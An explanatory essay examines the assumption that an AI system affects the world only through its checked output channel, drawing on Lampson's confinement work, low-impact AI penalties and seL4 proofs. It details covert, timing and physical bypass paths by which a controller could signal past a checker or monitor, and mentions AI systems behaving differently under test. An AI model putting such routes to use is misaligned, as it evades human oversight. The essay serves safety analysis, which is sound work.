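# The assumption that an AI system affects the world only through its output channel

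## What does the assumption say, and where did it come from?

Some researchers want AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety. Such a proof usually concerns the system's outputs, meaning the messages it sends or the commands it gives to machinery. But people care about effects on the world, and acceptable outputs guarantee acceptable effects only if the system can't affect the world in any other way. This premise is called the complete-mediation assumption. It shares its name with a rule of computer security but is much stronger than that rule.

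Suppose an AI controls a gas-fired plant on a regional power grid. Once an hour, it is allowed to send one 8-bit number over a wire to set the plant's output, from 0 (off) to 255 (full power). A small device on the wire checks each number against the current state of the grid and either lets it through or replaces it with a safe one. The wire is the designated output channel, and it carries 192 bits a day. This arrangement is attractive because the device can check the numbers without anyone having to understand the controller.

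*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) splits a proof of this kind into three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world. In this case, it consists of equations that calculate the mains frequency from a setting and the present demand. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, such as a frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability of failure. Here the verifier has only 256 possible settings to check at any given moment.

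Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that the world model cover every potential future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Equations whose only input from the controller is the byte on the wire can meet that requirement only if nothing else about the controller makes a relevant difference. Anyone who writes such equations is making the complete-mediation assumption, even if they don't state it.

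### A missing arrow

Write C for the computation: everything that goes on inside the machine during the hour, every memory write and every branch, with its timing. Write O for the byte on the wire and W for the state of the world outside afterwards. The assumption is then a causal graph,

C → O → W

with no other arrow, or chain of arrows, from C to W. Any such extra route is a bypass path. (Sensors also carry information from the world back into the next hour's computation. The assumption has nothing against that.)

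The same thing as an equation:

P(W | do(C=c), do(O=o)) = P(W | do(O=o)) for all c and o.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and it distinguishes setting a quantity from observing it. P(W | O=200) is the probability of some outcome given that an observer saw the number 200 go down the wire. P(W | do(O=200)) is its probability when a technician unplugs the controller and forces 200 onto the wire. These can differ a lot. The controller sends high numbers on cold evenings, when demand strains the lines, so a logbook might show more blackouts at high settings even if high settings prevent blackouts. Similarly, do(C=c) means that someone makes the machine run a particular computation c, whatever it would otherwise have run.

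An experimenter fixes both the computation and the byte on the left side of the equation, but only the byte on the right. If the two sides are equal for every c and o, then O screens off C from W, meaning that the computation makes no further difference to W once the byte is fixed.

We intervene on C instead of just observing it because C and W can be correlated even when there is no bypass path. Suppose the controller has read a storm forecast. An observer who already knows the byte can still learn quite a lot from the controller's memory about whether lines will come down tonight. So P(W | C=c, O=o) differs from P(W | O=o), but only because the weather influences both the forecast and the damage. With do(C=c), the experimenter writes the forecast into memory, which doesn't affect the weather. This removes the correlation the weather created, so any remaining effect of C on W is causal.

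One way to test the equation is to hold the byte at 137 and run two programs for an hour, one that idles and one that multiplies large matrices. Any systematic difference outside the box is evidence of a bypass path. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence against one, because the condition covers all c. The checker has to handle only 256 values of o, but it relies on a premise about more computations than anyone could ever test. A machine with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion memory states, and a computation is a sequence of those states.

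Whether the assumption holds also depends on what O includes. If O is just the number, then the exact time the number arrives is not part of O, and anything in the world that responds to that time responds to C by a bypass path. An engineer can redefine O to include the arrival time, but then the checker has to check that too.

Two 2026 papers state versions of the premise for software agents. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a program, the Airlock, that carries out an agent's request (such as a payment or a hotel booking) only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the request complies with an agreed contract. To extend their theorem from the Airlock's records to the world, for any agent, they assume isolation, meaning that apart from the requests the Airlock selects, nothing the agent does through any channel changes the world, the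 records or a routine in progress. They add that what happens in the world during a request must not depend on the agent's computation, which is very nearly the screening-off condition in words.

The lemma they derive from it is weaker than the equation. It is a form of noninterference (what one component does cannot change what another observes). Under the lemma, whatever can happen during a request with the agent running could also happen with all the agent's processes switched off. If a transformer on the grid might fail anyway, and the controller's activity makes the failure ten times more likely, the equation is false, but the lemma's conclusion still holds because the failure was already possible without the controller.

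They usually secure isolation with a sandbox that has no network route, except to the agent's model provider where the contract allows it. When the contract does allow it, the model, which is most of C, runs on somebody else's hardware outside the sandbox, and the assumption has to hold there too.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved a result about PocketFlow, a small framework through which language models call tools. The proof covers every action that an AI could put through the framework's typed action interface. It assumes what they call effect exclusivity, which means that every externally visible effect the agent can have passes through that interface and appears in the mathematics as a modelled event. They state this assumption openly and list runtime bugs, kernel vulnerabilities and hardware faults among the things that fall outside the theorem.

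### Checking every access

Ciliberto and colleagues trace their assumption to two security texts from the 1970s. The older one, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), came about because the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. It reported an expert panel's conclusion that the commercial systems of the day could not withstand a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who programs the machine to reach data they have no right to.

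The panel based its remedy on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it for every reference, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) specifies that the monitor must also check the operating system's own references.

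Anderson's example of a failure shows how the requirements work together. On one Honeywell machine, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory. But the operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that check suspended, even while doing a job for a user. One could defend the design by counting GCOS III as part of the monitor, but the monitor would then fail another requirement, because GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely.

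Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder named the rule complete mediation and gave it its best-known wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It was one of their eight design principles. They wrote that the rule has to hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, as well as in normal running, and that the system needs a foolproof way to tell where each request comes from. They also advised designers to distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the grid checker approves 137 at six o'clock and stores the approval, it will approve 137 again at seven, when a line is down.

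Both texts also state what they leave out. Saltzer and Schroeder used "protection" in a narrow sense, for techniques that control how running programs access stored information. They treated locking the computer room and shielding the computer against interception of its electromagnetic radiation as part of the wider subject of security, and mostly set these measures aside. They warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, can breed false confidence in the system as a whole. Anderson assumed physical security and properly working hardware, and remarked that hardware failure had so far had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. This division of labour was reasonable for the Air Force's problem, but a proof about an AI system's effects on the world must also account for the parts that the monitor leaves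 out.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) starts from a situation in which a customer is harmed even though all the access checks work. The customer runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. If the service does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong answers as evidence. If it passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign of the leak. Confinement means running the service so that it can pass information only to its caller.

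Lampson listed ways a service can leak data, starting with simple ones. A service with memory can keep the data until the service's owner next calls it. It can also write the data to a file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends, or send the owner a message. It can even hide data in the bill, since the owner has to get a copy. A strict format for bills only reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

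His next leak requires only permission to read files. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service can therefore hold a file open to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and one of the owner's programs can read the bit by trying to open the file and checking for an error. One file carries the data, and two more act as clocks, signaling when each program is ready for the next bit. With these three files, the programs can pass bits indefinitely. A reference monitor would approve each step, because each program opens only files it has permission to open.

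In the subtlest leak, the service sends a signal without using a file. It varies its mix of computing and disk traffic, and another program on the same machine detects the resulting changes in speed. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that codes from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, though a smaller effect means a slower rate.

He sorted the leaks into three groups. Storage channels use anything the supervisor (the core of the operating system) keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read. He included the file-lock trick in this group. Legitimate channels are ones the service is supposed to use, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are not meant for communication. On the grid, a shared log file would be a storage channel, and the controller's use of a shared processor would be a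 covert one. The legitimate channel is the byte itself. If 136 and 137 are both safe, the choice between them can carry one bit an hour past the checker to anyone who reads the plant's output. This effect runs through O, so it is not a bypass path, but a world model that contains only the gas plant will leave it out.

Lampson then looked for rules that would confine any program, assuming that the program keeps nothing in memory from one call to the next. Total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program, is sufficient but useless in practice because it rules out even requests to the supervisor. These must be forbidden because the file locks show that even innocent-looking requests can leak information, and being paged in and out of memory counts as an implicit request. A less strict rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call others, but any that the customer does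 not trust must also be confined. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer must trust it.

For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Even a bill can work this way, though Lampson admitted that the idea sounds absurd. With a purchase order, the buyer states the price and the seller can decline. The supervisor must hold the program to what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing it down or generating pointless disk traffic. A masked grid controller would show the same processor load and disk activity every hour, whatever it was working out. Lampson expected masking to be inefficient, and said a customer who can live with some leakage might limit the capacity of the covert channels instead.

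All of this works only on channels that someone has already identified. The supervisor's designers have to list every channel and block each one, but Lampson wrote that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He listed the channels he could think of and treated the list as complete for the sake of argument, whereas the complete-mediation assumption holds only if the list is actually complete.

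### Information, requests and causes

Covert channels are easy to confuse with side channels, a term that does not occur in Lampson's note. A program uses a covert channel to send information out. A side channel is a physical or timing by-product of a computation from which an observer can learn something, whether or not the program is sending anything. The same power meter can be used for either. If a technician sees the grid controller's power consumption jump at ten to six and infers that it has begun to replan, she is using a side channel. If the controller works hard for a minute to signal 1 and idles for a minute to signal 0, it is using a covert channel. A programmer can defend against a side channel by rewriting the program, for example so that its running time no longer depends on the secret, but this does not work when the program itself is the sender.

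Both terms describe information that reaches someone, but the assumption also rules out effects that convey no information to anyone. For example, the controller's waste heat could trip a breaker in the next cabinet and cut the power without anyone learning anything from it.

The AI premise differs from the security rule here. Complete mediation, in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, applies to accesses, in which a program requests an object and a guard can refuse. Giving off heat involves no request, so the guard has nothing to refuse. A system can therefore satisfy the rule by correctly checking every access and still have any number of arrows from C to W.

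*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers what an action causes as well as what the agent requests. It separates Req(a), the protected effects that an agent requests with an action a, from Eff(S, a), the effects that occur when the action runs in state S, and requires Eff(S, a) to lie inside Req(a). The two sets can differ because a modified tool may do more than its call suggests. This improves on checking the request alone, but the scheme still ties every effect to an action. The grid controller computes for most of an hour between bytes without taking any action, and the complete-mediation assumption covers that time too.

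### Which paths matter

Read literally, the assumption is false for every physical computer. A computer draws current and gives off heat, both of which vary with what it is computing, and neither goes through the output channel. The grid controller takes its power from the grid it controls, so its computation affects that grid directly.

Suppose the controller draws 200 watts more when busy than when idle. On a grid carrying 10 gigawatts, that is two parts in a hundred million, which is too little to push the frequency out of its band, and an engineer would be right to ignore it. Now suppose the controller is a large model in a data centre whose load can swing by 100 megawatts. That swing is one percent of the grid's load. No checker monitors it, and it can happen even when every byte on the wire is safe.

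So a usable version of the assumption has to claim less. One way is to replace W, the whole state of the world, with S, the event that the safety specification holds:

P(S | do(C=c), do(O=o)) = P(S | do(O=o)) for all c and o.

For practical purposes the 200-watt path drops out of this version and the 100-megawatt path stays in. (Strictly, even the 200 watts might shift the probability by some minute amount, so a careful proof would put a bound on the difference and not claim equality.)

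The drawback is that whether a path matters now depends on the specification. For a specification about mains frequency, 200 watts is negligible, but it becomes a serious problem if the specification also says that the controller must not reveal the grid's weak points to outsiders. By Lampson's argument, any effect that an outsider can measure is enough to carry a message.

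## What does a safety guarantee lose if the assumption is false?

If an AI system can affect the world other than through its output channel, a valid proof about its outputs is still valid, but it no longer bounds the system's effects on the world. How much protection remains depends on whether the world model includes the path that bypasses the channel and, if it doesn't, on how likely that path is to matter.

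### Where the premise enters

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to predict what a "given output" would cause in the world. For the grid, a user would typically ask the model what happens to the frequency if demand is 9 gigawatts and the byte is 137, and wouldn't have to ask about the controller's internals.

The framework also takes no position on boxing, the practice of running an AI in isolation with tightly restricted inputs and outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that earlier boxing proposals tried to limit an AI's influence by limiting the kinds of channel it has, whereas they use formal verification of the output as the gate. They say the AI cannot interact with the world "directly" because the verifier must approve any output. On the grid, this covers only what the AI sends over the wire. Approving every byte doesn't prevent effects through the power supply, so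 the gate is enough only if complete mediation holds, and the framework doesn't specify who must ensure that it does.

One of their examples takes this step in a single sentence. They imagine an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add facts to a library of formal mathematics. Such an agent, they write, will never be exposed to actions that would meaningfully influence the real world. That may be true of everything on its list of actions. But it might run on thousands of processors, and the list leaves out what those processors do to the power supply or to other programs on the same machines. (They also rely on the agent knowing little outside mathematics and computer science.)

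The formal version of their definition, in an appendix, builds the premise into the types of the functions. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and gives a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state s and an action a and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation, because the modeller may have no good reason to settle on one. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

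Suppose two grid controllers compute the same policy, π. One is an efficient program on a 200-watt computer. The other runs an enormous search in a data centre, and its load swings by 100 megawatts. Both get the same verdict for a given m, because π does not include the power used to compute it. A modeller could include the machine in s by adding its physics to the world model, but the appendix does not require this.

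### The coverage clause

Definition 3.1 in the main text requires the world model to cover every relevant future effect, but the appendix omits this requirement. The requirement covers effects "of the AI system and its environment", not just those of the AI's output, so it includes bypass paths such as heat, power draw and memory errors if they matter to the specification. An engineer who models only the output byte while the data centre's load is changing the grid frequency has not met the requirement.

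But the clause is only an instruction to the modeller. If the modeller leaves out a path, all of the verifier's calculations leave it out too, and the certificate looks the same as if the path did not exist. Someone else has to establish that the model is complete, and Dalrymple and colleagues give no procedure for that. This is Lampson's problem of listing every covert channel, extended to effects that carry no information.

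They add that the model should overapproximate the effects where feasible, meaning that it should allow for more than can really happen. This works well for a known path. The modeller lets the data centre's load take any value in its 100-megawatt range at any moment, and the verifier accepts a setting only if it is safe for all of them, so nobody needs to know what the machine is computing. If nobody has thought of the path, though, the only overapproximation sure to include it is one in which anything can happen, and then no setting is provably safe. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online essay about objections to the approach, called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". That seems too sweeping for the load on a power line, but it is about right for paths nobody has identified.

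Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. As a remedy, they describe Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's idea of provably compliant systems. Each basic part, such as a sensor, a memory device or a microprocessor, would come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would build larger systems from these parts and verify each system by verifying its parts in turn.

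Formally verifying hardware could permanently close some bypass paths. If a memory chip's specification requires that writing to one location leaves every other location unchanged, and the proof that the chip meets it is sound, then programs can't corrupt each other's data that way. But the specification might not cover radio emissions, in which case a chip could meet it while still broadcasting signals. Dalrymple and colleagues present hardware verification as a complementary approach, and their definition of guaranteed safe AI does not require it.

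Their other safeguard is to monitor the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and hand over to a trustworthy backup if any appear. Monitoring is useful even to someone who believes in the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate and monitoring checks whether it is. The commenter who mocked overapproximation liked this proposal but missed that point, and argued that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. Monitoring is probably the part of the framework most likely to catch a path that nobody listed.

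But it works only after the path has had some effect, and only on quantities that somebody measures. A frequency meter would pick up large swings in the data centre's load, but it would not reveal that an outsider was learning where the grid is weak from small swings well within the usual noise. The handover can also be a problem, because shutting down a safety-critical controller may itself be unsafe, as Dalrymple and colleagues warn. On a 10-gigawatt grid, cutting off a data centre that is drawing 100 megawatts removes one percent of the load at once.

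Dalrymple went on to run a research programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British government research agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) asked for models of "all the causal pathways" by which deploying an AI may cause harm. This is as broad as Definition 3.1, but the planned proofs are narrower. They would be about a neural network as a mathematical function, and producing an executable that reliably implements the function was only a stretch goal. Even a faithful executable would match the function only in its outputs, so the proofs would not constrain its timing or power draw.

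The choice of baseline also matters. In Dalrymple's example of a specification, an injury counts against the AI controller only if the person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Suppose an overheated cable in the machine room burns a technician. If "nothing" means that the machine is off, the burn counts. If it means that the machine runs as usual but sends no commands, the technician would have been burned anyway, so the burn doesn't count.

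By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million into tools for formal verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, Ammann judged that a timely international consensus on verified gatekeepers for AI had become less likely. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. The thesis therefore calls for tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and complete mediation could easily be one of these.

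### Three ways to be wrong about the grid

Even if a checker approves every byte with a valid proof, the grid can still be harmed. This could happen in three ways, only one of which breaks mediation.

The first is a bypass path, such as the data centre's load dragging the frequency down while every byte is safe.

The model may instead omit a variable downstream of the output. Suppose the plant burns gas from a pipeline that also supplies a second plant, and the model leaves out the pipeline. At setting 255 the gas pressure drops, the second plant shuts down and the frequency falls. The controller caused all of this damage through its output byte, since the same thing would have happened if a technician had unplugged the controller and forced 255 onto the wire.

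This problem is harder when people read the output. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. When an AI persuades someone to do harm, it acts through its message, and the missing variable is the reader's mind. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically. The world model defines a set of ways a person might behave, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for each. This is sound if the set is wide enough. But a very wide set includes doing something terrible after reading any message at all, so the verifier can't approve anything.

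Finally, an approved output may carry information that the checker doesn't detect. For instance, an outside accomplice might read a message in the choice between 136 and 137. Moon and Varshney accept a gap of this sort by leaving truthfulness and manipulation out of their proof, because a checker would have to interpret what the AI's output means.

One could also call the accomplice an omitted variable, and the line between the two cases is blurry. The practical difference is that an engineer can deal with the accomplice by changing the output. If the checker rounds every setting to the nearest ten, 136 and 137 both become 140, so the choice between them conveys no information.

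The screening-off equation is true for the pipeline and the accomplice but false when there is a bypass path. In the first two cases, the error is that the model's prediction given the byte o, Pₘ(W | o), differs from P(W | do(O=o)). A correct function of the byte exists, but the modeller hasn't found it yet. With a bypass path, the right answer depends on c, so no function of o alone can give it. Collecting more data about bytes only gives an average over the computations the machine ran while the data was collected. That average may fit the records very well and then fail when the operator installs a new program.

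These problems need different remedies. Even a perfect box would not address the pipeline, nor would a perfect model of the pipeline address the data centre's load. Moon and Varshney, whose proof has to assume effect exclusivity, recommend that high-assurance deployments combine it with sandboxing and with isolation that restricts what each component can do.

### What a bypass path does to the numbers

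Let B be the event that, in a given hour, a bypass path affects something the specification cares about. Harm happens either with B or without it, so

P(harm) = P(harm and not B) + P(harm and B) ≤ e + P(B).

The probability of harm is at most e + P(B), where e is the proof's bound on harm when no bypass path interferes and P(B) is the probability of a bypass. P(B) is enough to cover harm that occurs with a bypass, because that harm can't be more likely than the bypass itself. The bound holds even if the two kinds of failure aren't independent.

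Suppose the proof gives e = 10⁻⁶ and the chance of a bypass, P(B), is 10⁻³. The bound is then 0.001001. Reducing e a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, would lower the bound to 0.001000001, an improvement of about a tenth of one percent. Halving P(B) would roughly halve the bound.

This is an upper bound, so the real risk may be much lower. If one bypass event in a hundred leads to harm, the second term falls to 10⁻⁵ and the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That is still eleven times e, and the factor of a hundred has to be justified separately. An engineer might well be able to justify it for waste heat, but doing so is much harder if the AI may be choosing when and how to use the path.

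The proof supplies e but not P(B). One way to bound P(B) is to run the controller and count the hours without a bypass effect. If each hour is an independent trial, about 3,000 hours (four months) without a bypass effect are enough to be 95 percent confident that P(B) is below 10⁻³. To match the proof's 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence, the operator needs about 3 million such hours, or 340 years.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn against resting a guarantee on tests. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions, but other drivers may change how they drive once they get used to it. An AI system might also recognise the test environment and behave differently in it. Both warnings apply to testing for bypass paths. Unless someone can bound P(B) by a proof or a physical argument, the guarantee depends on test results,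 the kind of evidence it was supposed to improve on.

They also give a simple formula for a world model that may be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An unmodelled bypass path is one way the model can be wrong. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 10,000, the formula gives 0.905, so the guarantee permits a failure chance of about 9.5 percent. Our grid controller sends one byte an hour and would take about 14 months to reach 10,000 steps, while a controller that sends one byte a second would take less than three hours. To reduce the failure chance over 10,000 steps to one in a million, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰.

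The formula suits faults that occur at random at each step, but not design flaws. Suppose there's a one-in-a-thousand chance that a circuit board's design includes a bypass path. Running the board for longer doesn't raise that chance, though it does give the path more time to do damage. Redundancy doesn't help much either, because ten controllers of the same design all have the path or all lack it. If they have it, a thousand power plants using that design could malfunction at the same time.

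Dalrymple and colleagues answer a broader objection, that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. They reply that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model, and the formula shows how, provided somebody can estimate ε. They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This seems reasonable for harms that require a plan, but waste heat can trip a breaker without one. Finally, they argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. However, it does so only for the variables it contains, which leave out any path that nobody thought of.

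The proof is still useful because it caps the risk of harm through the byte at one in a million. Without that cap, that risk might be far larger than the risk from any bypass path. But the operator can't quote one in a million as the risk from the whole system.

### Penalising every other influence

So far the AI has had no part in keeping to its output channel. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving it a goal that discourages other kinds of influence. The AI maximises

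U = u − μR,

where u is an ordinary goal such as filtering spam, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that the AI can't make up for a huge impact by doing its task extremely well.

They measure impact against a world in which the AI never starts. The signal that starts it passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the event that the signal gets through X, and the event that it doesn't ¬X. The AI then compares its probabilities for the future given X and given ¬X. No two such futures match atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by millions or billions of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell v, and one possible penalty is the largest difference in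 probability for any cell:

R = maxᵥ |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|.

An AI that changes nothing is no use to anyone, so they add what they call an unsafe output channel. The AI may send a message O, and the penalty exempts the message by conditioning on it:

R = maxᵥ |P(v | X, O) − P(v | ¬X, O)|.

The second term makes sense only if the same message is possible when the AI is off, so a backup system sends a random one. If O is the controller's byte, each value has probability 1/256. A 100-character sentence, drawn from 26 letters and a space, has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴³, which is still not zero. Armstrong and Levinstein aim to block the AI's other routes of influence and confine the risk to the message, which they don't claim is safe.

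The new penalty looks a lot like the screening-off condition. If R is zero, then once the message is fixed, whether the AI was on makes no further difference to the chosen variables. So in this design the AI is meant to bring about something close to complete mediation, whereas the guaranteed-safe framework assumes it.

Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability and mention in a footnote that a causal version might be preferable. It would be preferable on the grid, because the controller sends high numbers on cold evenings. A 200 from the controller is therefore evidence of cold, while a 200 from the random backup isn't. Unless the AI's probabilities already take the temperature into account, the AI is penalized for weather it didn't cause.

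A more serious problem is that the AI calculates R with its own model of the world. If the AI can affect the world only through O in this model, then fixing O removes all of its influence. R is then zero whatever the hardware does (leaving aside the weather problem), so the penalty can't restrain anything. The design can help achieve complete mediation only if the AI's model includes the bypass paths that the penalty is supposed to close.

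The list of variables also has gaps. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity consumption because it differs between X and ¬X no matter what the AI does. They would allow the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation, as it is at 200 watts. A data centre whose demand swings by 100 megawatts would probably be detectable in the county's total. The designers would then have to drop that variable too, leaving the path unmonitored, or accept a penalty that the AI can't avoid.

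The maximum is also flawed. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no variables. The first is always "no" when the AI is off and always "yes" when it is on, and the other 29 behave like fair coins either way. No cell ever has a probability above 1 in 2²⁹, so R is about two in a billion, even though one variable has changed for certain. Armstrong and Levinstein offered this formula only as an example. A safer measure, d, is the largest difference in probability over any set of cells, which is 1 in this case.

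Even a small d does not establish that the wider world has barely changed. Suppose an overseer drops the exemption for the message, works out how each byte affects the listed variables, and finds that d is tiny. This d is correct only if mediation is complete, because a calculation that starts from the byte leaves out the load, the heat and every other effect that does not pass through the wire.

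The overseer also needs a premise about the variables that aren't on the list. Suppose that harm, when it happens, puts the listed variables into some set of alarm cells T with probability at least k. Then P(T | X) is at least k times P(harm | X) and at most P(T | ¬X) + d, so

P(harm | X) ≤ (P(T | ¬X) + d) / k.

With P(T | ¬X) = 0.0001, d = 0.001 and k = 0.5, the chance of harm is at most 0.0022. If k is 0.001 and the other values stay the same, the bound is 1.1, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

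Armstrong and Levinstein argue, in effect, that k is large for the disasters they worry about most, because an AI could hardly gain great power without changing some of a billion well-chosen variables. This is plausible for an AI that takes over the world, but much less so for one that leaks the grid's weak points, since none of those variables need change until somebody uses the information.

Their design also deliberately lets some effects through. In one of their examples, an AI makes a voter a breakfast with apricots, which partly causes the voter to swing a very close election. They want this to count as low impact because the AI had no way to predict it. They see the AI's limited foresight as an advantage, since it helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But many bypass effects are accidental. If the grid controller's model doesn't include the breaker in the next cabinet,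 the heat from its processors adds nothing to R, even though it trips the breaker.

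## How much of the assumption can be proved about the software?

Some bypass paths run entirely through software. For example, the grid controller might overwrite the checker's memory, or leave data where another program will pick it up and send it out. A proof about the operating system can rule out such paths for every program the controller could run, which testing cannot do. The most developed proofs of this kind are about seL4, a small operating-system core. They cover memory well but timing only in part, and they assume the hardware works correctly.

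### Noninterference

These proofs are meant to establish noninterference, a property that Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They modelled a computer as a machine that takes commands from its users, changes state and returns outputs. The components that must not affect each other are called domains, and each domain is a user or a group of programs.

Suppose Alice works on secret fault reports and Bob is a visitor on the same computer. Write w for all the commands the two of them give, in order, and purge(w) for the same list with Alice's commands deleted. Let out(w) be everything Bob sees. Alice does not interfere with Bob if

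out(w) = out(purge(w)) for every w.

Lampson's file lock fails this test. Bob gets an error if he tries to write to a file that Alice has open, but his attempt succeeds if her command is deleted from the list. The designer could fix this by giving each user a separate copy of the file. The test still allows Bob to affect Alice, which is fine if only her data is secret.

This is close to the screening-off condition, since it is about what would change if Alice did something else. But out(w) contains only what the modeller has decided Bob can see. If it includes the text on his screen but not when the text appears, the equation can hold even while Alice signals to him by slowing down his programs.

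### The seL4 proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does little more than hand out memory and processor time and pass messages between programs. A program can use an object only by invoking a capability, a token that refers to the object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores the tokens itself, so programs can't forge them.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, meaning that from any starting state and for any sequence of events, the code can do only what the specification allows. The work took about 25 person-years. In 2011, Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved integrity, meaning that a running program can change only what its capabilities permit. They also proved that no program can acquire more authority than the access policy gives it. If the grid controller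 has no capability to write to the checker's memory, it can't rewrite the checker, whatever code it runs.

In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) then proved a form of noninterference for all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. They divide the machine into partitions, which take turns on the processor on a fixed schedule. A policy lists which partitions may send information to which others. It can let A send to B and B to C without letting A send to C directly.

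In the grid example, an engineer could put the controller, the checker and the driver for the wire into three partitions, with one-way links from the controller to the checker and from the checker to the driver. The theorem would then rule out any direct flow of information from the controller to the driver through memory or the kernel. This gives the same graph, C → O → W, except that W is now only the driver's partition.

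Their property, called nonleakage, is slightly weaker than the one in the Alice and Bob example. It keeps one partition's contents from leaking to another, but it doesn't hide the fact that a partition has run, which is clear from the schedule anyway. They proved it one step at a time. After any step, a partition's contents may depend only on its own earlier contents, the scheduler's, and, if the policy lets the running partition send to it, the running partition's. If every possible step satisfies this rule, the property holds for every run.

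Murray and colleagues proved this about the specification, then carried it over to the C code by refinement. The second step is hard. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why with a random-number generator whose specification requires only that it return some integer. A program that always returns a secret key meets this specification, because the key is an integer. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every choice that the specification left open and a user program could observe. This took 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

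The proof also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For instance, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. The effect of one partition deleting its capability therefore depends on whether another partition still has one, and that difference can carry a signal. Murray and colleagues required the system to put a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a container nobody can reach, so that no partition ever holds the last one.

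In 1973, Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list a system's covert channels. A proof like this doesn't need the list for channels through state that the model includes, because it must cover every step and fails at any step that leaks. Channels outside the model are still as hard to list as they were then.

### What the kernel proofs take for granted

Murray and colleagues assume that the hardware matches their model, and that the compiler, the start-up code and the kernel's 450 lines of assembly code are correct. They also assume a single processor in a physically secure place. In a later overview, Klein and colleagues describe a proof that the binary code correctly implements the C code, which removes much of the need to trust the compiler.

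In their example of how the hardware assumption could fail, somebody moves seL4 to a new chip with extra registers, which the kernel neither reads nor clears between partitions. The theorem could still hold, even though one partition could leave a message in the registers for the next. The model also leaves out memory cells that change when nobody has written to them.

The assumptions about devices are restrictive. Direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor, must be off. The only interrupt allowed is the timer's, so drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for new events. Partitions must not be able to communicate through an external device. These conditions are realistic for a 200-watt controller on one processor. A large model in a data centre can't meet them, because it runs on many processors and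 relies on DMA to supply them with data.

The model mostly leaves out timing, counting only timer ticks. Murray and colleagues say the kernel certainly has timing channels through shared caches. A partition can also overrun its turn by making a system call just before the switch, because the kernel doesn't handle the timer interrupt until the call finishes or reaches a suitable stopping point. The researchers thought nobody could fully rule out timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that engineers should aim to reduce how much data the channels can carry.

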